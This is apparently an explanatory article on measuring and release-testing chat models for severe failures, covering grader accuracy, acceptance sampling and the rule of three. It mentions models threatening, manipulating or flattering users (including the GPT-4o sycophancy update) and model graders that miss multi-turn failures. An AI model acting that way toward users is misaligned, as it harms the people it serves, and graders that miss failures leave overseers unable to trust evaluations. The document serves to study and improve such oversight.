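A single pooled score can hide a rise in critical failures. Suppose the current model produces 0 critical, 20 major and 180 minor failures in 10,000 sessions, and the candidate produces 10, 20 and 70. The total falls from 200 to 100, although critical failures rise from none to 1 per 1,000 sessions. Even if each critical failure counts ten times, the candidate still has the lower score, 190 against 200. A heavier weight would reverse the result here, but under any fixed weight a lab could still offset critical failures,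 such as threats, by removing enough minor ones, such as flattery. Separate limits for each severity level prevent this.

### Messages, sessions and users

Suppose a model fails severely in 1 of every 10,000 messages. If failures are independent across messages, the probability of at least one severe failure in n messages is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Unit | Model's messages | Share with at least one failure |
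|---|---|---|
| Message | 1 | 0.01% |
| Session | 20 | 0.2% |
| User, in a week | 200 | 2% |
| The same user, in a year | 10,400 | 65% |

All four rows describe the same model, so a lab could truthfully advertise that 99.99% of the model's messages are safe even if a newspaper correctly reported that it harms one heavy user in 50 every week.

In practice, messages are not independent. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) treats a model's responses to a repeated prompt as independent, as an approximation. He warns that shared model state or temporary server problems may link the responses, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small. Messages within a conversation are more strongly linked, because the model reads its earlier messages before writing the next one. Sharma and colleagues found that most of the patterns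 of reality distortion they identified escalated as the conversation went on. Failures also concentrate in certain topics and therefore in certain users. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

When failures cluster, the same failure rate per message affects fewer people, but each of them receives more failures. If each failing session contains five failing messages on average, 1 failure per 10,000 messages means one failing session per 50,000 messages, or 0.04% of 20-message sessions instead of 0.2%. If each affected user receives ten failing messages in a week, 0.2% of users are affected instead of 2%. A lab can't convert one rate into another without knowing how failures cluster, so it has to measure each rate directly.

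The session is the best main unit for a release test because manipulation often takes several messages to become visible, and separate sessions are closer to independent than messages within one. But a 100-message session gives the model more chances to fail than a five-message one, so the lab should also break down the failure rate by session length. The weekly failure rate per user is probably the most meaningful figure for the public.

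### Users in distress are not model failures

OpenAI published the best-known figures of this kind in October 2025, and people can easily misread them.

| Possible signs of | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure in the second row is based on a broader definition, which includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI described all of these figures as initial estimates and warned that small differences in measurement could change them considerably.

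The figures measure how many people may be in distress, not how often ChatGPT responded badly. At about 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people, and that number would be the same if ChatGPT had answered every one of them perfectly.

To get a failure rate, one would multiply the share of conversations that involve difficult mental health topics by the share of those in which the model failed. OpenAI gave only a relative figure for the second share, estimating that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable responses by 65% in real users' conversations of this kind. That could be a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI's test scores can't supply the missing rate, because the company built the tests from cases that its models handled badly, as its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states.

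### Why an accurate grader can be wrong most of the time

No lab can have people read millions of sessions, so models do most of the grading. Two figures describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and specificity is the share of clean sessions it does not flag.

When severe failures are rare, most of a grader's flags can be wrong even if the grader is accurate. Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and 100 of 100,000 sessions contain a severe failure. The grader flags 90 of those 100, along with 1% of the 99,900 clean sessions, or 999. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags, about 8%, are correct. A lab that counted every flag as a failure would report a failure rate of 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate. OpenAI makes the same point about its own detection and compares it to screening for a rare disease.

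If the lab knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the rate. Flags come from real failures and from clean sessions, so

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders. In the example, the correction gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 = 0.001, which is the true rate.

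The trouble is that the lab has to estimate the specificity, and when failures are rare a tiny error ruins the answer. With the same flags and an estimate only 0.1 percentage points off, the results are:

| Specificity the lab assumes | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | below zero, which is impossible |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |

If the grader's specificity is 99%, measuring it to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 38,000 clean, human-labeled sessions. People who read that many randomly chosen sessions would find about 38 severe failures and could estimate the failure rate without the grader.

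Real calibration sets are usually far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, tested a classifier's specificity on 94 examples, and the classifier got 91 right. The correction therefore failed whenever the classifier flagged fewer than 3.2% of cases, and the researchers set the estimate to zero. This was reasonable for their purpose, but in a release test it would turn a real failure rate of 1 in 1,000 into an estimate of zero.

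*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative that starts from the failure rate in a sample that people have labelled, then adjusts it by the difference between the grader's flag rates in the full test and in that sample. This method depends less on knowing the grader's exact specificity, but a random sample of 1,000 sessions would contain only one failure on average. The paper notes that reusing a calibration across models assumes that the grader behaves the same way on each. A new model may fail in new ways, so a lab should check the grader on sessions from the candidate model.

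### Two-stage grading with human review

A better approach is to use the model grader to choose which sessions people read. In the example, reviewers would read 1,089 flagged sessions instead of 100,000 and find the 90 real failures among them. Even if they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false flags, they would add only about ten false failures to the count. The grader's specificity would then mainly affect how many sessions reviewers have to read.

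Sensitivity remains hard to estimate, because reviewers never see the failures that the grader misses. In the example, ten failures remain among 98,911 unflagged sessions, and someone who read 1,000 of those at random would probably find none. A lab can instead test the grader on known failures from past incidents and red teaming, though these may be more blatant than the failures it misses. It can also have people read more of the sessions with borderline grader scores, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

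Each automatic stage misses some failures. The screening model that Sharma and colleagues used kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. If a grader then catches 90% of the failures that reach it, the two stages together catch about 81%. The first stage should therefore flag even doubtful cases, since later stages can remove false positives but can't recover missed failures.

Recent evidence suggests that 90% sensitivity is optimistic for the harder cases. On borderline messages that an earlier version had flagged, the model grader of Akbulut and colleagues agreed with human labels only 57.3% of the time. On clear examples that experts had labelled, it was right 94.8% of the time and caught 93.8% of the manipulative messages. If those figures and its precision of 92.8% describe one pooled set, its specificity was about 95%. With that specificity, if 1 message in 1,000 were manipulative,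 only about 2% of the messages it flagged would be manipulative.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined a model grader for a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of test conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the grader caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the grader flagged nothing. The correction formula cannot work without any flags. The grader did worst on problems that became visible only across several messages, such as the chatbot losing track of what "my order" referred to. Manipulation often becomes visible only in this way, whereas a threat usually fits in one message.

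The numbers are small and come from a single product, but the researchers also found why the check failed. The grader had written notes about possible bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but its form offered only three categories: understanding the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. The grader filed 113 of the 114 notes about order confirmation or the shopping cart under brand voice, and the pass-or-fail decision did not use those scores. A lab's grading form therefore needs a category for every kind of severe failure, and the people who decide on the release have to see a flag in any category.

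## How does acceptance sampling decide what may ship?

Once a lab can count severe failures, it needs a rule for deciding from that count whether to release a model, and it needs to know how often the rule will be wrong. Manufacturers have worked on the same problem since the 1920s. A buyer who receives 10,000 telephone parts wants to return a bad shipment but may not be able to test every part. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests a random sample of the shipment, counts the failures, and accepts or rejects all of it under a rule that the buyer and seller fixed beforehand.

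### From telephone parts to an international standard

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where its core ideas date from 1924. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) showed how to protect a buyer from bad shipments with as little inspection as possible. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) provided tables that an inspector could use without doing the mathematics.

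The Second World War spread the method well beyond telephones. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that the US military needed it for ammunition because testing every bullet would leave none to ship, but without any testing, bullets might fail in battle. According to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982), Bell Laboratories staff were heavily involved in the early sampling plans.

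The wartime system grew into a military standard, MIL-STD-105. A working group from the United States, Britain and Canada wrote its fourth version, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963). The department published the last version under the same title in 1989. It cancelled the standard on 27 February 1995 and referred buyers to civilian standards, according to EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1)*.

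The American Society for Quality's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (2003), usually known as ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, kept all of the tables after the cancellation. The international counterpart is ISO 2859-1, and its third edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), was published in January 2026. The main addition in that edition is rules that let inspectors skip some shipments from producers with a consistently good record.

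### What a sampling plan specifies

A lot is a group of units that come from the same source under essentially the same conditions, and that the inspector accepts or rejects together. The simplest plan for judging a lot consists of two numbers. The sample size, n, is how many units the inspector tests. The acceptance number, c, is the most failures the sample can have for the inspector to accept the lot. If n is 200 and c is 5, the inspector tests 200 units and accepts the lot only if five or fewer fail.

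A sample may not reflect the lot it came from, so the plan's designer must decide which mistakes matter and how often to risk them. For the buyer, the serious mistake is accepting a bad lot. The lot tolerance, also called limiting quality or LTPD ("lot tolerance percent defective"), is a failure rate so high that the plan must reject nearly every lot that has it. The consumer's risk is the probability that the plan accepts a lot with this failure rate.

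The seller wants to avoid having a good lot rejected. The acceptance quality limit (AQL) is a failure rate low enough that the plan should nearly always accept the lot, and the producer's risk is the probability that the plan rejects a lot with this failure rate. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives the customary values as 10% for the consumer's risk and 5% for the producer's. The designer allows the plan to either accept or reject lots with failure rates between the AQL and the lot tolerance.

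The "consumer" is whoever receives the product after inspection. Dodge and Romig even used the word for a factory department that receives parts from another department. For a chat model, the users are the consumers and the lab is the producer, but the lab usually also designs and runs the test.

### The operating characteristic curve

Suppose that each unit fails with probability p, independently of the others, and that the inspector tests n of them. Any particular sequence of i failures and n − i good units has probability pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. The failures can fall in C(n, i) = n! / (i!(n − i)!) different sets of positions, so the probability of exactly i failures is C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. The inspector accepts the lot if i is anywhere from 0 to c, which gives

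P(accept) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to i = c

The operating characteristic curve plots the probability of accepting a lot against the true failure rate p. It starts at 100% for a perfect product and falls as the product gets worse. Its height at the lot tolerance is the consumer's risk, and its distance below 100% at the AQL is the producer's risk. An ideal curve would drop from 100% to zero at a single failure rate, but achieving that would require testing every unit. Larger samples make the curve steeper.

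The binomial formula describes units from a continuing process. In a small lot, removing each unit changes the mix of those that remain, so statisticians use the hypergeometric distribution. The difference is usually negligible if the sample is less than a tenth of the lot. A chat model can produce any number of sessions, so the difference doesn't arise.

### A design worked in full

Suppose a buyer sets the lot tolerance at 0.1%, or 1 failure per 1,000 units, and the consumer's risk at 10%. If the plan allows no failures, the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, so the sample must be large enough that

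0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.1, which gives n ≥ ln 0.1 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,302

If the plan allows one failure, a bad lot can pass with either no failures or one, so the sample has to be larger. With 3,890 units, a lot with a 0.1% failure rate has a 2.04% chance of producing no failures and a 7.95% chance of producing exactly one, for a total just under 10%. A plan that allows two failures needs about 5,320 units.

All three plans give the buyer the same protection at the lot tolerance, but they differ for the seller. The table gives the probability that a lot passes under each plan.

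| True failure rate | 2,302 units, none may fail | 3,890 units, 1 may fail | 5,320 units, 2 may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 79% | 94% | 98% |
| 0.02% | 63% | 82% | 91% |
| 0.05% | 32% | 42% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

If a good product is one that fails in 0.01% of units, a tenth of the lot tolerance, its producer's risk is about 21% when the plan allows no failures, 6% when it allows one and 2% when it allows two. Allowing two failures instead of none would therefore reduce the share of good lots rejected from about one in five to one in fifty, but it requires 3,000 more tests per lot.

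An acceptance number means little without the sample size. Here, the plan that allows two failures is no more lenient than the one that allows none, because its sample is larger. A lot with a 0.1% failure rate is about equally likely to pass under either plan, and a lot with a 0.2% failure rate is less likely to pass under the plan that allows two.

The buyer and seller can also fix both risks and search for the smallest plan that meets them. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard procedure for this search and uses it to check the labels in machine-learning datasets. The procedure starts with an acceptance number of 0 and finds the smallest sample that satisfies the buyer and the largest that satisfies the seller. If the buyer's minimum exceeds the seller's maximum, no sample size works, and the search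 moves to the next acceptance number.

With the same lot tolerance, an AQL of 0.01% and a producer's risk of 5%, the search runs as follows:

| Acceptance number | Buyer needs at least | Seller can accept at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,302 units | 512 units | impossible |
| 1 | about 3,890 units | about 3,550 units | impossible |
| 2 | about 5,320 units | about 8,180 units | test 5,320 units |

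Dodge and Romig chose the acceptance number by cost instead. In their system, the inspector tests every remaining unit of a rejected lot, so mistakenly rejecting good lots is expensive. One of their examples has lots of 1,000 units, a lot tolerance of 3%, a consumer's risk of 10%, and a normal failure rate of 0.45%, at which they calculated the producer's risk.

| Acceptance number | Sample size | Producer's risk | Average units inspected per lot |
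|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 1 | 125 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 2 | 170 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 3 | 210 | 1.6% | 223 |
| 4 | 250 | 0.6% | 255 |

The plan with the smallest sample requires the most work overall, because more than a quarter of normal lots go on to full inspection. The plan that allows two failures requires the least.

These calculations assume that the inspector never misses a failure. If a grader catches only half of the failures, a product that fails at 0.1% looks like one that fails at 0.05%, and it passes the 5,320-unit plan 50% of the time instead of 10%. The plan also assumes that failures are independent, as the American Society for Quality states. Clustered failures violate this assumption.

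### Why an AQL plan protects the producer more than the consumer

Most published tables start from the AQL, not from the lot tolerance. The inspector looks up the size of the lot to find a sample size, then reads the acceptance number under the chosen AQL. For a lot of 3,201 to 10,000 units at the usual inspection level, the sample size is 200, as in the table that QCADVISOR (2023) reproduces. With an AQL of 1%, the standard plan then allows up to 5 failures. The binomial formula gives its operating characteristic curve:

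| True failure rate | Probability that the lot passes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 2% | 79% |
| 3% | 44% |
| 4.6% | 10% |

The seller of a lot at 1% runs a risk of under 2%. A buyer gets the usual 90% protection only against lots that are 4.6 times worse than the AQL, and a lot at three times the AQL passes almost half the time. (The military standard used the Poisson approximation for samples above 80 units, which puts that figure at 45%.)

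The American Society for Quality defines the AQL as the "worst tolerable process average" for a continuing series of lots, and warns that it doesn't by itself describe the buyer's protection for any single lot. An AQL of 1% therefore doesn't guarantee that no more than 1% of a lot is defective. ANSI's *ISO 2859-1:2026*, an online introduction to the current standard, incorrectly describes an AQL of 1% as allowing no more than one defective item in 100. In 2003 the society stopped recommending the older name, "acceptable quality level".

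The buyer's protection comes largely from rules that apply over a series of lots. Under the Department of Defense's 1963 rules, which later versions largely kept, the inspector switches from normal to tightened inspection after rejecting two of five consecutive lots. A producer who keeps sending lots that are 3% defective has an 88% chance of triggering the switch within the first five. In a 125-unit plan that *Attribute Sampling Plans* takes from the tables, tightened inspection lowers the acceptance number from 5 to 3. Making the same change in the 200-unit plan cuts the chance that a 3% defective lot passes from 44% to 15%. If quality still doesn't improve, the buyer stops sampling the producer's lots until the producer corrects the problem.

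None of this helps a buyer who receives only one lot. For isolated lots, the military standard advised choosing a plan by its limiting quality and consumer's risk. ASTM, which publishes the current Dodge–Romig tables, similarly recommends plans based on lot tolerance when each lot matters separately.

A new chat model is closer to an isolated lot. ISO intends its AQL tables for a continuing series of lots that one producer makes using one process, whereas a lab may change the training data, the reward signals and the model itself between releases. Tightening the test for the next model also doesn't help people the current one has threatened. A lab should therefore set the lot tolerance and consumer's risk first, then choose a sample large enough to keep the producer's risk acceptable.

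### Second samples and repeated tests

Double sampling saves work when a lot is clearly good or clearly bad. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares two plans for lots of 1,000 units. Under the single plan, the inspector tests 134 units and accepts the lot if no more than 3 fail. Under the double plan, the inspector first tests 88 units, accepts the lot if 0 or 1 fail, and rejects it if 4 or more fail. If 2 or 3 fail, the inspector tests another 88 and accepts the lot if no more than 4 of the 176 units fail.

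Both plans accept a lot with 5% failures about 8% of the time. The single plan accepts a lot with 1% failures 97% of the time, and the double plan accepts it 98% of the time. But the double plan requires only about 106 tests on average for a lot with 1% failures, because the first sample is usually enough to decide. Its main disadvantages are the extra administration and the wait for a second sample if each test takes days. Multiple sampling allows up to seven samples in the 1989 standard, and sequential tests allow a decision after every unit.

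Double sampling controls the consumer's risk because the designer calculates it for both samples together. An inspector who improvises a second sample after a disappointing result loses that protection. Suppose the plan is to test 2,302 units and allow no failures, but one unit fails. The inspector knows that one failure in 3,890 units would also have been acceptable, and tests 1,588 more. If the inspector always does this, a lot with a 0.1% failure rate passes about 15% of the time instead of 10%. If the inspector is also willing to continue to 5,320 units and allow two failures, the risk reaches 18%, even though each of the three rules has a risk of only 10% on its own.

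Resubmitting a rejected lot raises the same problem, because a bad lot will eventually pass if the seller can keep resubmitting it. The 1963 standard allowed resubmission only after the seller had re-examined every unit and removed or corrected the defective ones.

### Plans that allow no failures

Buyers often refuse any lot whose sample contains even one defect of the most dangerous kind. Under a special rule in the 1963 standard, the responsible authority could reject a lot if a sample contained one critical defect, and could also require the supplier to inspect every unit.

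A lot can contain failures and still pass a test with an acceptance number of zero, and such a test can even be lenient. In the 1989 tables, the smallest sample for an AQL of 0.1% is 125 units, with no failures allowed. A lot with a 1% failure rate, ten times the AQL, passes this test about 28% of the time. The same lot has practically no chance of passing the test that allows two failures in 5,320 units. Allowing zero failures is still appealing when the failure is a threat to a user, because few people would want to sign a document accepting two threats in advance.

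Plans that allow no failures also do a poor job of separating good products from bad ones. To have a 95% chance of passing, a product must have a failure rate about 45 times lower than the lot tolerance. The rate must be about 11 times lower if the plan allows one failure, and about 6.5 times lower if it allows two. For this reason, the 1989 standard let inspectors replace a plan that allowed no failures with one that used a larger sample and allowed one.

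An acceptance number above zero still allows people to act on each failure. Under the 1963 standard, the buyer could accept a lot and still refuse each defective unit found in it, and the AQL didn't give the supplier the right to knowingly deliver a defective unit. A lab could likewise investigate every threat it finds in testing, even if there are few enough for the model to pass.

### Removing the defects from rejected lots

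In the system of Dodge and Romig, inspectors don't simply send a rejected lot back. They test all of it and replace every defective unit, a procedure called rectification. Only accepted lots then still contain failures, and only in the part that nobody inspected. If lots have N units and the inspector also replaces the failures found in samples, the average failure rate after inspection is

average outgoing quality = P(accept) × p × (N − n) / N

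*Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example with lots of 2,000 units, a sample of 50 and an acceptance number of 2. If 1% of incoming units are defective, nearly every lot passes and the outgoing rate is also about 1%. If 10% are defective, most lots fail, inspectors remove the defective units from them, and the outgoing rate is only about 1.1%. The outgoing rate peaks at about 2.7% when the incoming rate is about 4.5%, because many bad lots still pass. This peak is the average outgoing quality limit, which Dodge and Romig date to 1927. It caps the long-run average outgoing defect rate whatever the factory produces, though a single lot can be worse.

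The guarantee depends on finding the bad units and removing them. Nobody can do this with a chat model's future sessions, because they don't exist when the model is tested. A lab can retrain a rejected model or restrict its use, as Microsoft did when it shortened Bing's conversations, but the result is a different product that needs a new test.

### What the consumer's risk does not tell you

A consumer's risk of 10% means that a product at the lot tolerance has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that a product that has passed is bad can differ from 10%, because it also depends on what share of the products tested are bad.

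Suppose every product fails at either 0.01% (good) or 0.1% (bad), and inspectors use the plan with 5,320 units and two allowed failures. About 98% of good products pass, and 10% of bad ones. For 1,000 products, Bayes' theorem gives these results:

| Bad before the test | Bad products that pass | Good products that pass | Share of passing products that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 885 | 1% |
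| 50% | 50 | 492 | 9% |
| 90% | 90 | 98 | 48% |

The test and the consumer's risk are the same in every row, but the chance that a product is bad after it passes ranges from about one in a hundred to almost one in two. A developer whose training method usually produces manipulative models would therefore release many bad ones even with a sound test.

Specialists make this mistake too. Klie and colleagues correctly define the consumer's risk as the probability of accepting a bad batch, but later describe it as a probability about the error rate of a batch that has already passed. Dodge and Romig were careful to avoid this. They used the number of failures in the sample to decide what to do with the lot, not to estimate its quality.

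Calculating the chance that a released product is bad requires a prior probability, such as the share of earlier products that turned out to be bad. A factory with thousands of past lots can estimate this fairly well, but a lab with a handful of comparable models can't, and people who disagree about the prior will disagree about the result. The consumer's risk avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a prior. On average, no more than 10% of products at or beyond the lot tolerance will pass, whatever the share of bad products.

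### Deming's objection

In his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming urged managers to stop depending on inspection to achieve quality. He credited Dodge himself with the remark that nobody can inspect quality into a product. By the time an inspector rejects a lot, the factory has already paid to make the defects, and rejecting the lot doesn't fix the machine that caused them.

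Deming also argued mathematically that a buyer who knows the failure rate of a stable process should test either everything or nothing, whichever costs less. In a perfectly stable process, every unit has the same independent chance of failing, so the failures in a sample carry no information about the rest of the lot. If that chance is 1%, the plan with 200 units and five allowed failures would reject 1.6% of the lots, but their untested units would be no worse on average than those in the accepted lots. If a test costs $1 and a missed defect costs $50, testing everything and testing nothing cost the same at a failure rate of 2%.

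This argument depends on the buyer already knowing the failure rate. With a new supplier or a new process, the buyer uses the sample to find out whether the rate is closer to 0.01% or 0.1%. A lab with an untested model is in the same position, so Deming's mathematics doesn't make its release test pointless.

Defenders of sampling also reply that rejection gives producers a reason to improve. Dodge and Romig reported that their plans led factories to control quality during production, because the alternative was to pay for full inspection of rejected lots. The current ISO standard relies on the "economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance" for the same purpose, and ANSI repeats the phrase. Some buyers can apply pressure more directly, as Ford did in the early 1980s when it required its suppliers to prove that their processes were under statistical control. But *Attribute Sampling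 Plans* points out that a small manufacturer often lacks the power to demand such proof and has to rely on sampling.

Deming's view has nevertheless gained ground, even in the military. One defence standard, whose purpose is reproduced by Engineers Edge, encourages contractors to submit their own methods of preventing defects in place of prescribed sampling. A lab needs both prevention and sampling because they do different jobs. A test for sycophancy could have stopped the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but OpenAI would still have had to change the training to make the model less sycophantic.

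## What can a test without failures prove about a chat model?

A model with a worrying rate of severe failures can still get through a few thousand test sessions without one, either by luck or because the test is so badly designed that it never triggers them. A short formula gives the highest failure rate that could plausibly go undetected by luck, but it only works if every session is an independent draw from the conversations users will really have, and tests of chat models rarely meet that condition.

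### The rule of three

If a model fails in a share p of sessions, and sessions are independent, a test of n sessions finds no failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which this probability is exactly 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely. To find it, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

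For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. After 3,000 sessions without a failure, the lab can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?", and drug safety specialists still use it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance that applies the rule to side effects that doctors report only after a drug goes on sale, and warns that this can make the side effects look more common than they are. The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, so even a model that never fails would get a bound of 0.1% after 3,000 sessions.

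The formula also gives the size of the test. To keep the consumer's risk below 5% with no failures allowed, a lab needs 299 sessions if the lot tolerance is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1%, and 29,956 if it is 0.01%. (The 2,302 sessions in the earlier example allowed a risk of 10%.)

### The weight of a clean result

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out how far a test without failures should change a reviewer's opinion by comparing two hypotheses about a model. Its failure rate is half as high under one as under the other.

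Suppose a model fails on either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts, and a reviewer considers the two rates equally likely. A test of 520 prompts, the size of the popular test suite AdvBench, would find no failures 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower one, a ratio of 0.77. After a clean result, the reviewer should put the chance of the higher rate at 44%. If the test found exactly one failure, the ratio would be 1.54 and the chance 61%. Kaur measures such ratios in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The clean result gives 0.375 bits of evidence for the lower rate, and the single failure gives 0.625 bits for the higher rate.

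The balance depends on the failure rate in question. These are Kaur's figures for 520 prompts:

| Failure rate of the worse model | Clean result | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 bits towards the better model | 2.8 bits towards the better model |
| 0.5% | 1.9 bits towards the better model | 0.9 bits towards the better model |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits towards the better model | 0.63 bits towards the worse model |
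| 0.01% | 0.04 bits towards the better model | 0.96 bits towards the worse model |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits towards the better model | 0.996 bits towards the worse model |

For rare failures, a clean result is nearly worthless, while one failure is worth almost a full bit. The two carry equal weight at a rate of approximately

ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

where r is the better model's failure rate divided by the worse one's. With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this crossing rate is about 1 in 750. It falls in proportion to the size of the test, reaching about 1 in 144,000 with 100,000 prompts.

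Kaur correctly concludes that above the crossing rate a clean result outweighs a single failure, but this is less surprising than it sounds. If the worse model's failure rate is 1%, it should fail about five times in 520 prompts and the better one between two and three times, so a single failure is evidence that the model is the better one. A single failure counts against the model but carries less weight than a clean result only when that rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

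A test without failures is also a poor way to tell similar failure rates apart. The chance of seeing no failures in 2,995 sessions is 5% if the failure rate is 0.1%, and 22% if it is 0.05%. Such a result is good evidence against the 0.1% rate but weak evidence for choosing between the two. Kaur calculates that a lab needs 4,602 sessions without a failure to shift the odds between them by a factor of ten.

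#### Eight test suites

Kaur then asked what eight widely used suites could establish if a model passed them without a failure. The largest, a subset of SafetyBench, has 2,100 questions, and the smallest, XSTest, has 250.

| True failure rate | Prompts needed for a 5% risk | Chance of a clean result, 520 prompts | Chance of a clean result, 2,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% | almost none |
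| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% | 81.1% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% | 97.9% |

Seven of the eight test sets are large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but none can rule out 0.1%. Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. A lab that wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. It would detect that fall 23% of the time with AdvBench and 59% of the time with the SafetyBench subset.

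These figures depend only on the number of prompts and an assumed failure rate, so they don't rank the suites by quality. The suites also measure different things. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. AdvBench and HarmBench consist of adversarial prompts, so passing them would reveal little about whether a model threatens users who make ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe.

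#### Red-team campaigns

A skilled tester can gather evidence faster than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. One campaign that fails to break the model then provides 3.17 bits of evidence that it is safe, as much as about 4,400 prompts without a failure when comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the campaign would also break 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns provide only 2.92 bits, so a high attack success rate doesn't show that a test is good.

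The campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the tester sends, because each message depends on the replies before it. The lab also has to measure the campaign's power, which it could do by running it on a reference model known to make threats and on one known not to. The percentages above are Kaur's illustrations and do not describe any real campaign. Even a well-measured campaign shows only whether a model gives way under pressure, not how often it fails in ordinary use.

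Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that the failure rates are assumptions, because labs publish few real ones. The conclusion that some rates are too low to test depends on a budget of 100,000 roughly independent trials. With that budget, a test without failures can halve the odds only for rates above about 1 in 72,000. A lab with more computing could test for lower rates, and Kaur leaves open whether adaptive testing could do better than the formula.

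### Sessions that resemble one another

Few labs write 3,000 unrelated conversations. They more often start with a hundred or so situations and vary the wording. If the model handles one version of a situation well, it will probably handle the others well too, so each extra version adds less information than a new situation would.

The loss depends on ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of two sessions from the same family. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. If each outcome has variance σ², the total number of failures in a family of m sessions has variance

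mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first term is what independent sessions would give, and the second comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

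With 120 families of 25 sessions and a correlation of 0.1 within families, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 3,000 sessions then provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.34% instead of 0.1%.

Measured correlations can be higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers from language models to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. The 2,400 answers therefore carried as much information as 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a set of questions about industrial maintenance, each rule produced about 45 questions, and the correlation between questions from the same rule was about 0.9, so together they carried little more information than a single question.

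Neither study measured threats or manipulation, so a lab can't simply borrow their values. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows that the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. The relevant correlation is between severe failures, and a test without failures provides no way to estimate it. The same problem arose in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), where an event occurred in none of 141 cases from nine experimental configurations. Treating the cases as independent would have put the upper bound on its rate below 3%, but the researchers cautiously counted only the nine configurations, which gave a bound of about 30%.

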